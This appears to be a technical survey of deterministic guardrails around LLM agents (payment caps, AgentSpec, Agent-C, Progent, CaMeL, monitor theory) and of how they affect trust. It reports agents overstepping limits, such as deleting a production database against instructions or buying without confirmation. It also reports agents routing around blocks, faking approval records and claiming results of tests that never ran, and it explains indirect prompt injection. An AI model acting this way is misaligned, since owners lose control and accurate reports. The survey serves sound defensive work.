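# Deterministic guardrails around LLM agents and their effect on human trust

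## What deterministic guardrails and trust are

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a text one small piece, or token, at a time. An LLM agent is a program in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as software that sends messages, edits files, queries databases or moves money. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so developers often place ordinary code between the model and its tools to check each proposed action against fixed rules before it runs. This code is called a deterministic guardrail because it gives the same verdict on the same action and state every time. It can block the action, change it or hold it for a person to review.

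*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A rule that the model cannot bypass seems like an obvious remedy, and perhaps also a reason for people to trust the agent. These are separate claims, and both depend on exactly what the rule controls.

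### How an agent acts, and why it varies

In an example from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), with a few details added, an assistant works for the owner of a small firm and has two tools, one for sending email and one for transferring money. The owner writes, "Pay Maria for the August work and let her know." A program combines this request with standing instructions and a description of the tools, then passes the text to the model. The model generates a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with given arguments, in this case to transfer 300 to Maria. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model continues from the updated text, this time calling the email tool, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a closing answer instead of a tool call.

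The model produces text, and other software acts on it, for example by moving money from a bank account. A guardrail sits between the model and that software.

Ray's assistant works under three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list. It must never transfer more than a daily cap (say 500) to any one recipient. It must send nothing after the owner revokes its access. Each rule is a policy, meaning that it limits what the agent may do and is precise enough to check. Each is also a safety property, meaning that it requires something bad never to happen, so any violation can be identified at a definite step. "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because no single moment proves that the agent has broken it.

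Give the assistant the same request twice and it may act differently. One reason is that most systems choose tokens partly by lot. The model assigns a score z to each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the "temperature", sets how evenly the probability spreads. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-service agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities come to about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. More than a third of runs would therefore begin with something other than the lookup. The chosen token then joins the text from which the model continues, so a small difference early on can end in a different tool call,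 a different result and a different next step.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the top-scoring token each time, which removes random sampling but not all variation. Computers round when they add long decimals, so the order of addition can change the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers change this order when they process several requests together, and the last digit can decide between two nearly tied tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one fixed prompt, run in a batch of eight identical copies, produced an output that diverged from the stand-alone output at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 copies matched the stand-alone output. Because this is a single prompt, it shows that such differences can occur but not how often. No setting removes variation from outside the model, such as a changed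 account balance or a tool that times out.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' actions, rather than their wording, vary when a task is repeated. It ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, at a temperature of 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Most of the differences in arguments were harmless to the task, such as "Alice" instead of "alice" in a lookup that ignores capitals. They could still affect a guardrail, because the arguments include details such as the recipient and the amount. A case-sensitive rule, for example, may treat "Alice" and "alice" as two people.

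Yagubyan tested mostly models from 2024 and 2025, but the problem persists in newer ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times on each task, with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

### Three ways to restrain the assistant

Writing the rules into the agent's standing instructions is easy and often works. An instruction makes a forbidden transfer less likely but can't rule it out, because it is only more text for the model to continue from and nothing checks the transfer against the cap. The Replit assistant, for example, violated an instruction it had been given.

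A neural guardrail adds a second trained model that examines the action or the message. *guardscope* (2026) lists several, among them Llama Guard, a classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs, and LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for manipulative prompts with a check of the agent's behaviour against its stated goal. Such a model suits the rule on personal data, because "this text contains personal data" is a semantic predicate, a condition that depends on meaning. The sentence "she is back at work after the operation" reveals something about a person's health without containing a name or number. A trained model may well detect that, but it will sometimes let a forbidden action through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block). In Ray's description, the judging model gives a score and flags everything above a threshold, so the designer can lower the threshold to reduce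 misses, but this increases false blocks.

Enforcing the daily cap doesn't require judging meaning. Code keeps a total for each recipient and day, adds the proposed amount and compares the sum with 500. If Maria has already received 300 today, a second transfer of 300 would bring the total to 600, so the code blocks it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies checks of this kind in an airline setting. Before a call that would change a record, the check reads the database, tests the call against a coded rule, such as which reservations qualify for cancellation, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The check itself writes nothing and calls no other model. *LEANGUARD* (2026) distinguishes whether a call is permissible from whether it is well-formed. The second transfer to Maria is well-formed, because its recipient and amount are valid, but it isn't permissible because she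 has already received 300 that day.

Companies already sell deterministic guardrails. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, places a gateway between an agent and its tools and checks every request against written policies. When a policy engine is attached, the gateway blocks any request that no policy allows.

Neural and deterministic guardrails can overlap. AWS also lets a policy base its decision on a content-safety score from a separate checker. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar mixture in VeriGuard, a system that proves its policy code correct in advance but uses an LLM at run time to match the agent's data to the policy's arguments. In such hybrids, the rule is fixed, but its input comes from a model that can be wrong. A classifier with frozen weights on well-controlled hardware would also give the same verdict each time on the same input. With ordinary code,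 a person can also read the rule and work out the verdict beforehand.

### What the word "deterministic" promises

People use "deterministic" to mean at least three things: that the check is repeatable, that the agent is predictable, and that the outcome is correct. Only the first follows from the definition.

A deterministic check guarantees the same result only for the same action in the same state. If the check limits total transfers, a transfer of 300 that passes at nine o'clock can fail at noon because another 300 has gone out in between. The check is consistent, but an owner who cannot see the running total may find it erratic.

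A deterministic guardrail leaves the agent as variable as before. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) write that processing inside the bounded region may vary, but the rule for accepting its result must not. Two runs can therefore produce different results that both satisfy the rule. The assistant might pay Maria 300 in one transfer one day and pay someone else in two instalments the next, and the cap would block neither. A block can also add variation, because the agent may respond by giving up, asking the owner, or looking for another route.

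Some controls make agents more repeatable, but their effect needs to be measured. Mandl and colleagues report an experiment by Dhage in which forcing tool selection, fixing the set of process states and validating outputs had mixed effects on whether repeated runs matched. Validating the agent's whole plan against a fixed format before any tool ran removed the remaining variation in most configurations.

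A deterministic guardrail does not guarantee a correct result either. If the firm has two contacts named Maria, a transfer of 300 to the wrong one is under the cap and goes through. A keyword filter for personal data will miss the sentence about the operation every time. In *Addressing trust requirements*, Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026) argue that the ambiguity of natural language makes LLM systems harder to verify than randomness does, since engineers have long verified systems with random behaviour. A deterministic check does not remove that ambiguity.

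Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review one study of agents in simulated customer service. Guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The general point doesn't depend on the exact figures, which deserve little weight because they come from a single study that Dantas and colleagues want to see replicated.

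Commercial writing tends to conflate these meanings. The consultancy Xebia contrasts a model that usually does the right thing with one that is "guaranteed to do the right thing", then presents deterministic evaluation of requests as the layer the reader needs. Such a layer can guarantee that certain listed wrong actions do not run, which is a much weaker guarantee than doing the right thing.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

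Most research starts from a definition of trust between people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust only arises when the trusting party has something to lose, as the owner of the firm does, because the assistant could empty an account or leak a customer's details.

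Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not the same as trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody brings any. This distinction matters for guardrails because their main selling point is a predictable verdict.

Their definition also assumes a party that seems to act with a will of its own, so whether it applies to software is a matter of interpretation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) extended the idea to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An attitude is slightly different from a willingness, and the difference matters when researchers choose questions for a trust scale. Both definitions treat trust as a state of mind, separate from behavior.

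Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence (meaning well towards the trusting person) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts), but their model covers these qualities as the trusting person perceives them. Lee and See compare trust with what the machine can actually do, which is more useful for judging a guardrail.

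Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether a person accepts an agent's output, delegates to it, checks its work or overrides it. Reliance often follows trust, but an employee may use an agent because the employer demands it, and a person who trusts an automated system may have no time to switch it on. An agent's owner may also say "I trust it" but still read every email before it goes out. A study that records only what people say or only what they do can miss this mismatch.

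Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to what Lee and See call misuse. In their example, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust is therefore not always better. An owner whose trust is calibrated might let the assistant make small payments without supervision, because the cap limits the loss, but still read any email that mentions a customer.

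That owner trusts different parts of the system to different degrees, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For guardrails, the most important distinction is between trust in the agent and trust in the guarded system. The first concerns what the model would do without guardrails, and the second concerns the agent, the checks and the people who maintain them, taken together. An owner may think the assistant is careless with money and still let it handle payments because the cap exists. Mayer and colleagues expect strong controls to hinder trust in the controlled party, since people may attribute its good conduct to the controls. A guardrail could therefore raise trust in the guarded system while leaving trust in the agent unchanged or lowering it. An owner who sees the cap work flawlessly for a month could also wrongly conclude that the assistant is careful with personal data, though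 the cap provides no evidence of that. The questionnaire item "Do you trust the assistant?" does not distinguish between these cases. Mayer and colleagues respond to such a question by asking what the other party is trusted to do.

### Two questions

A guardrail's effect on an agent's safety can differ from its effect on people's trust in the agent. A check that users don't see may prevent losses without changing anyone's opinion, while a reassuring notice on the screen may change opinions even if it doesn't prevent any losses.

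Researchers do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Axetorn and colleagues used design science research, a method that produces knowledge by building an artefact for a practical problem and evaluating it against stated requirements. They built a chatbot for personnel questions, and their interviews with 11 people after a trial provide evidence about trust. They also measured trust through the faithfulness and relevance of the chatbot's answers and its resistance to hostile prompts, but these measure trustworthiness. Both kinds of evidence are necessary to find out whether a guardrail makes people trust an agent more and whether they are right to.

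## How a deterministic guardrail is built around an agent

Software outside the model runs its tool calls, so developers can insert a guardrail at that step. Designs differ in what information the guardrail uses and how much they leave the model to decide.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose the assistant sent Maria 300 this morning and now proposes to send her another 300. The guardrail has to intercept the second transfer after the model generates the call and before the bank receives it. In LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, one function runs every step of the agent's loop. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches its checks to that function, so a check can run before a tool starts, after its result arrives or when the agent finishes.

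*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to install a guardrail. A developer can add it to the agent's program, or a user can route the agent's traffic through a separate server. The server requires no change to the agent, but it misses any tool that runs inside the agent's own program. A guardrail controls only the calls that pass through it. For example, a cap on an agent's bank transfer tool would not protect the account if the agent could also open the bank's website in a browser. The safety guarantees in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) explicitly assume that every change to the system goes through the guardrail.

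After interception, a parser turns the model's text into a tool name and a list of arguments, here "transfer", "Maria" and 300. The guardrail then looks up whatever else the rule requires. It should take the running total from the payment records rather than the conversation, where the model may have got it wrong. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses small functions for this lookup, written by the tool's developer, that can read the tool's data but not change it. A system by He and Yu goes further and keeps the true state away from the model. The model works with a version that lacks identifying details such as network addresses, while the check uses the real one.

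With this information, the guardrail can evaluate the daily cap:

```
check transfer(recipient, amount):
    accounts = contacts that match recipient
    if accounts has more than one entry:
        verdict = ASK the owner which one
    else if accounts is empty, or amount <= 0:
        verdict = BLOCK, "recipient or amount not valid"
    else:
        lock the total for this account and day
        sent = amount already sent to this account today
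        if sent + amount > 500:
            verdict = BLOCK, "only (500 - sent) left today"
        else:
            add amount to the total
            verdict = ALLOW
        unlock the total
    log the call, the data used and the verdict
    return verdict
```

The second payment to Maria would exceed the cap, so the verdict is a block with the message that 200 is left.

Much of this code deals with cases that the English rule doesn't mention. Without the test for negative amounts, a transfer of −300 would lower the total and make room for more spending. Without the lock, two transfers of 300 that arrive together could both read a total of zero and both pass. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no other process changes the tools' data. The code also adds the amount before the bank confirms the payment, so a failed transfer uses up part of the cap until someone corrects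 the total. A full version would have to define when a day begins.

Besides allowing, blocking or asking, a guardrail can change the action. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' rules makes a self-driving car keep a longer distance when another vehicle is within ten metres. Changing the action works less well for payments, since cutting Maria's payment from 300 to 200 would leave her partly paid although nobody decided to do that.

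The log lets someone reconstruct the decision later. In He and Yu's design, each entry holds the proposed action, the model's justification, the verdict and the action that ran. It also holds a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the state that the check used and another of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 public agent projects and found that high-assurance auditing was rare, though moderate isolation of the agent was common.

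Finally, the guardrail reports the block to the model. Progent can end the run or refer the matter to the user, but by default it returns a message with the reason for the block and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments". The reason is useful because it lets the assistant tell the owner that 200 is left. The instruction is riskier because, in the customer-service study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, blocked agents often found another unsafe route. If the developer instead writes "do not retry; report this to the owner", the agent makes fewer such attempts but also completes fewer tasks.

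In a prototype for managing cloud servers, He and Yu measured a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds for the whole sequence, while a model call often takes a second or more.

### Checks on the call and its circumstances

The simplest guardrails check only the call itself. A schema check compares each argument with a description of what it should be, such as a number for the amount and text for the recipient. A range check adds limits, such as an amount between 0 and 500. The developer has usually written most of the schema already, because the model needs a description of each tool to call it. These checks need no stored state and add negligible delay, but they can't enforce the daily cap, which depends on earlier transfers.

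Choosing the limits can take more work. *ConfGuard* (2026) concerns agents that plan machine maintenance, where a fixed range would be too crude. Its check compares a proposed value with a physical model of the machine, which someone first has to build and calibrate.

AgentSpec is a small language for rules that depend on the situation. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more conditions) and an enforcement (what to do if all the conditions hold). Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a request to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. Their rule activates before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. The running example's rule on personal data would look like this, with "!" meaning "not":

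```
rule @protect_personal_data
trigger SendEmail
check   !is_approved_recipient
        contains_personal_data
enforce stop
end
```

The owner can read this rule without being a programmer, but the difficult part, the function `contains_personal_data`, is not shown in the rule. Somebody has to write that function, and the rule would read just as well if the function were a poor list of keywords. One of Wang and colleagues' functions detects untrusted websites by searching a program's text for addresses that are not on a list. They acknowledge that tracing data through the program would be more accurate.

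Enforcement can mean stopping, asking the user, running a predefined action or having the LLM re-examine its plan. In the last case, the check still activates predictably, but what happens next depends on the LLM's output. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead, so the guardrail can miss cases that the developer forgot to write a rule for.

Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules by hand to cover 750 risky coding cases and 12 rules to cover 250 cases involving household robots. Evaluating the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole agent run. When they had an LLM write the rules instead, some were too narrow and others too broad. The LLM sometimes protected only the configuration files named in its examples when it was asked to protect all critical ones. Its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer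 water a plant.

### Rules about what must come first

Some rules concern the order of actions. For instance, a customer-service agent should identify a customer before opening that customer's order. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce such rules. It keeps a trace, a list of every tool call so far with its arguments and result. Its rule language has terms such as Before, After and Seq (for "sequence").

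Suppose the owner must confirm any transfer above 200. In Agent-C's notation, with r and a for recipient and amount, the rule would be roughly:

Before( transfer(r, a), a > 200, confirm(r′, a′), r′ = r and a′ = a )

Agent-C translates this into a formula of first-order logic, in which t and t′ are positions in the trace:

∀t [ call(t) = transfer ∧ a(t) > 200 ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( call(t′) = confirm ∧ r(t′) = r(t) ∧ a(t′) = a(t) ) ]

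In words, every transfer above 200 must have an earlier confirmation with the same recipient and amount. The formula shows more clearly than the English that one confirmation satisfies the rule for every later transfer of the same amount to the same person, so the assistant could pay Maria 300 five times after a single approval. Preventing this would require a payment number or some other way to match each approval to one transfer.

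Who records the user's approval also matters. Kamath and colleagues added a tool to their test environment that notes the approval in the trace. If the model can call such a tool on its own, it can record an approval that the user never gave. A button that the user presses, with ordinary code recording the approval, would prevent this.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The call passes if some continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule. This test suits a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", because an open file isn't yet a violation. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error.

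Agent-C works while the model is generating its output. If the developer has access to the model's token probabilities, Agent-C can discard a forbidden call, go back to the point where the call began and generate another, with a penalty on repeating the same mistake. Commercial providers don't usually give that access, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again for a whole new call. In a comparison on retail tasks with one small model, prompting again raised the average output from about 360 to 600 tokens. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's next input.

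The solver has a time limit of two minutes, and Agent-C discards any call that the solver hasn't approved. If a rule is complex enough to reach the limit, Agent-C could accept a call on a fast computer and discard the same call on a slow one, which weakens the claim that the check is deterministic.

In tests by Kamath and colleagues with a mid-sized model, tasks took an average of 333 seconds with no guardrail, 409 seconds under AgentSpec rules and 480 seconds under Agent-C. Wang and colleagues had found that the AgentSpec rules themselves take only milliseconds to run. Most of the extra time probably comes from what agents do after the guardrail blocks an action, such as trying again or asking the user for something. Timing the check alone can therefore greatly understate the delay for the user.

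Writing formal rules also takes expertise that many developers lack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated one retail policy into Agent-C's language, and the resulting rules scored the same as the handwritten ones in a test with one agent model. But Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which only 25 to 34% of LLM translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. They regard writing the rules correctly as the main bottleneck for the field.

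### Permissions that fit the task

A fixed set of permissions has to cover everything the agent might ever do. The agent needs permission to send email when asked to "let Maria know", but not when asked to "summarise my unread messages". If it has that permission while summarising, an attacker could exploit it by hiding instructions in one of the messages, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The agent may follow those instructions as though they came from its owner.

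Progent gives each task its own permission policy, a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The guardrail applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. If the policy's writer forgets a rule, the guardrail therefore blocks a legitimate call instead of letting a harmful one through.

An LLM first writes the policy using only the owner's request and the list of tools, so its input contains nothing from an attacker. For "Pay Maria's August invoice and let her know", the policy might allow the agent to search the invoices, transfer money to Maria and email her. The LLM proposes updates to the policy as the agent works. After the agent has read the invoice, the policy might narrow from allowing any transfer to Maria to allowing only a transfer of exactly 300.

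The invoice could also contain hidden text that tells the assistant to send 400 to another account, and the LLM that updates the policy might fall for it. Progent guards against this by comparing the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. An SMT solver tests this condition. Any other update needs approval, which the developer can assign to a person, to fixed rules for each tool, or to a setting that accepts or refuses everything. In Shi and colleagues' tests, about 6% of updates needed approval. That is a light burden if the person reads each request carefully, because a wrong approval gives the attacker the permission.

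Progent compares policies deterministically, but an LLM writes them for each request, so two identical requests can start with different permissions. Organisations can add fixed policies that take priority over the generated ones, but these can't enforce the daily cap because Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call. They can limit each transfer to 500 but can't add up the day's transfers. The LLM could lower the limit to 200 after the first payment to Maria, but the cap would then depend on the LLM updating the limit correctly.

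Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions. If someone changes the total on the invoice from 300 to 450, the transfer still goes to Maria and fits the task. The delay comes mainly from extra model calls: one to write the first policy and up to two more after each tool result.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL addresses prompt injection by tracking where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the owner's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from documents. Ordinary code runs the program. If the owner asks the assistant to email Maria the total of her latest invoice, the program might be:

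```
invoice = find_latest_invoice("Maria")
total   = extract(invoice, "total due")
send_email("Maria", "Your total is " + total)
```

Hidden instructions in the invoice can influence the second model, but they can't add a step to the program because the model's answer only becomes the value of `total`. They could still change the total, so the software labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool runs, a policy function written for that tool checks the labels. The function for transfers could refuse an amount that comes from an outside document, or hold the transfer for the owner to approve.

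The policy has to test the right argument. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted. An attacker then can't alter the message but may be able to choose who receives it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine. If one file is open to the owner and Maria, and another to the owner and the accountant, then a text that draws on both is open only to people on both lists:

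{owner, Maria} ∩ {owner, accountant} = {owner}

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the corresponding policy, which lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The guardrail can then apply the assistant's email rule by checking where text came from instead of interpreting what it means. The sentence "she is back at work after the operation" carries the label of the personnel file it came from, so the guardrail can block it without testing for health information.

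The drawback is that harmless text picks up labels too. *SPA* (2026) describes how FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, keeps one combined label for everything in the planning model's input. Once the input includes a personnel file, even a note about office hours counts as confidential. FIDES limits the problem by storing sensitive results in variables outside that input, and a second model extracts only the details the task requires.

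*Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to agents that work through a command line, discusses a looser policy that also lets data go to unauthorised readers if no untrusted content influenced the decision. This policy stops an attacker from extracting data, but it wouldn't satisfy the owner's rule, because the assistant could still send personal data to the wrong person by mistake. Labels must also survive when one agent passes work to another, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to preserve them.

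Someone has to label every data source and write a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They estimate, based on typical model speeds, that running ten emails through the second model could add more than ten seconds. They also note that CaMeL treats the owner's request as fully trusted, so an owner who pastes in text from a fraudulent message can corrupt the plan before any label applies. Both work for a security company that proposes improvements to CaMeL.

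### Leaving the model less to decide

Developers can also leave fewer decisions to the model. In Agent Script, a language from the business-software company Salesforce, the developer writes a fixed workflow, and a compiler turns its steps into a graph that ordinary code follows. The software calls an LLM only at steps where the developer has written instructions for it, for example to interpret a customer's question or phrase a reply.

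Salesforce's main example is a bank transfer. The script collects the two accounts and the amount, then checks the amount against a limit and against the balance. If both checks pass, it sets the variable `validation_passed` to true. Until then, the transfer tool isn't in the list of tools the model receives, so the model can't call it. Once the tool is available, the script fills in the accounts and the amount from stored values so the model can't change them.

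The limit in this example applies to single transfers. If a customer asks to transfer more than the limit, the script offers to split the payment into smaller ones, which a daily cap should prevent. Agent Script stores values only for the length of a conversation, so a daily cap would have to check the bank's records.

Fixed workflows have their own pitfalls. Salesforce warns developers never to let the LLM set the variable that unlocks a tool. A tool also stays available after it has run unless the script locks it again, so the model might, for example, repeat a transfer. Code placed after the model's reply usually runs, but the software skips it when a tool's result goes straight to the user, so a check placed there could silently fail to run.

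The developer writes both the rules and the workflow here, which takes more work at the start and whenever the process changes. In return, steps that run as plain code avoid the delay and expense of a model call. Salesforce acknowledges that an overly rigid workflow becomes costly to maintain and handles real conversations badly. Its account describes the product but includes no measurements.

Kim and Ailamaki (2026), in *Confining Nondeterminism*, let the model plan more freely but don't let it execute the plan. Their design is for agents that carry out scientific research. Such an agent may report that a classifier reached 94% accuracy when no test ever ran. In this design, the LLM can only edit the plan, which is a graph of steps with a saved version history. Separate software runs the plan without ever calling the LLM, and a result enters the project's record only if a step in the plan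 produced it.

Kim and Ailamaki compare the LLM to the part of a database that chooses how to carry out a query, where a poor choice makes the answer slower but not wrong. The comparison is imperfect because an LLM can also plan the wrong experiment. The design guarantees that the record matches what ran, but the researcher still has to judge whether the experiment was worth running.

The researcher and the LLM write the plan together, while engineers build the software that executes it. That software has to store every version of the code, data and results, and record which step used which. This takes storage and engineering work but can save time later, because the system can reuse the results of any step whose inputs haven't changed. Kim and Ailamaki cite a measurement in which fewer than 10 to 20% of the partial plans that agents generated for data tasks were unique. Their paper describes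 a design and leaves prototype results to a later version.

An assistant built this way would add "transfer 300 to Maria" to a payment plan instead of calling the bank. The owner could read the plan before it ran, and the record would show which payments went out. But the owner can't count on reversing a payment the way a researcher can return to an earlier version of an experiment. The software that runs the plan would still have to check the daily cap before each transfer.

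## Formal results on which rules a check can guarantee

AgentSpec, Agent-C and Progent have different rule languages, but they all check an agent's actions while it runs. Some rules are impossible to enforce this way, however well developers build the check. Computer scientists had worked out many of these limits before LLM agents existed, by studying programs that monitor other programs.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

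In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and shut it down if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating-system controls work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only rules that are safety properties.

In the proof, the monitor observes only one run of the program, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks independently of other runs. The monitor can't observe future steps, so it can't allow a violation on the chance that later steps will correct it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A rule that meets all these conditions forbids certain beginnings of runs, which makes it a safety property.

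A monitor can't exactly enforce a rule about what outsiders can infer, because such a rule concerns more than one run. Suppose the assistant writes "budget approved" to a supplier only when a certain employee earns less than 50,000. The message looks harmless, and it reveals something about the salary only because the assistant would have written something else if the salary were higher. The monitor never sees that other run. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop such leaks enforce a stricter rule. For example, a monitor that uses data labels can block harmless text.

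A safety property can be unenforceable. "Never leave a customer waiting more than 24 hours for a reply" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But shutting the assistant down at hour 23 doesn't prevent the violation, because the customer is still waiting. In Schneider's version, no user may go without a resource for more than a set number of seconds. If the limit counted program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by stopping the program. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's framework, and Ray credits their work with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

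### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more powerful monitor, the "edit automaton". It can withhold an action, let the program continue as though the action had gone through, and release the action later. Databases do something similar when they save a group of changes only once the whole group is complete.

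Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if whatever reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves alone any program that would obey the rule anyway. Without the transparency requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound.

The rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation isn't a safety property, because a payment without a confirmation might still get one. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation and then releasing both. If no confirmation comes, the automaton doesn't release the payment.

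This works when a compliant program keeps returning to points where everything it has done so far satisfies the rule, so that the monitor can release what it holds. Ligatti and colleagues call such rules renewal properties. "Every file that the program opens must eventually be closed" is not a renewal property, because a program could open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never release anything. The payment rule would have the same problem if each payment needed its own confirmation and payments kept overlapping.

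Holding back an action also requires that the program can continue without its real effect. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then cancel the email. Similarly, a monitor can't hold back a payment until it is confirmed if the confirmation is a bank receipt, because the bank won't issue one until the money has moved.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents. The system runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real files, and a proxy holds any outgoing network request. Software then uses the command's calls to the operating system to work out which files it read, changed or tried to upload. If the policy allows all of these actions, the system makes the changes permanent and the proxy sends the request. Otherwise, the system discards both, so a folder that the agent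 deleted in the disposable layer stays intact in the real files. However, nobody can recall a network request once the proxy has forwarded it.

### Ray's theorem about irreversible actions

Ray starts from actions that can't be undone. The guardrail takes the agent's past actions and proposed next action as input. It must allow, block or replace the proposed action before anything happens, and it must be sound and transparent.

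Ray proves that such a guardrail can enforce a nonempty policy exactly when two things are true: the policy is a safety property, and the guardrail can recognise its good histories. "Nonempty" means that at least one course of action complies. A good history is a finite list of actions that hasn't yet broken the rule. If h is the history so far, a is the proposed action and Good(P) is the set of good histories for policy P, then the guardrail follows one instruction:

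allow a after h if and only if (h followed by a) ∈ Good(P)

The agent can never produce a bad history, because the history is good at the start, each allowed action keeps it good, and a blocked action has no outside effect. The guardrail never interferes with an agent that follows the rule, because such an agent never proposes an action that would make the history bad.

No guardrail can block every forbidden run and allow every compliant one if the policy isn't a safety property. Such a policy forbids some endless run even though each of its finite beginnings could still turn into a compliant run. Suppose an agent proposes this run one action at a time. At every step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, could still belong to a compliant run, so transparency requires the guardrail to allow the proposed action. The guardrail therefore allows every action, and the forbidden run takes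 place.

Under the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, a guardrail has to allow the payment, because an agent that will confirm it later starts the same way as one that never will. If the confirmation never comes, the money has already gone. Replacing the payment doesn't help either, because a different action would disrupt the compliant agent and an equivalent payment could also go unconfirmed.

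A developer can approximate this rule with a safety property, such as "make no new payment until the previous one is confirmed." This doesn't ensure that the confirmation ever arrives, but it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

A guardrail must be able to recognise good histories, and whether it can depends on its memory. Ray's model allows it a fixed number of internal states, a fixed number of stored values and a separate counter for each recipient or similar key. If the guardrail can instead be any program, the requirement is that some algorithm can always decide whether a history is good.

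### The cap and the revocation rule

To enforce the rule that the assistant must send nothing after the owner revokes its access, the guardrail needs a single yes-or-no value that records whether access has been revoked. It allows messages before revocation and blocks them afterwards.

The daily cap of 500 needs a counter for each recipient and day. Suppose the assistant proposes three transfers to Maria:

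| Proposed transfer | Already sent today | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 300 | 0 | 300 | Allow |
| 150 | 300 | 450 | Allow |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | Block |

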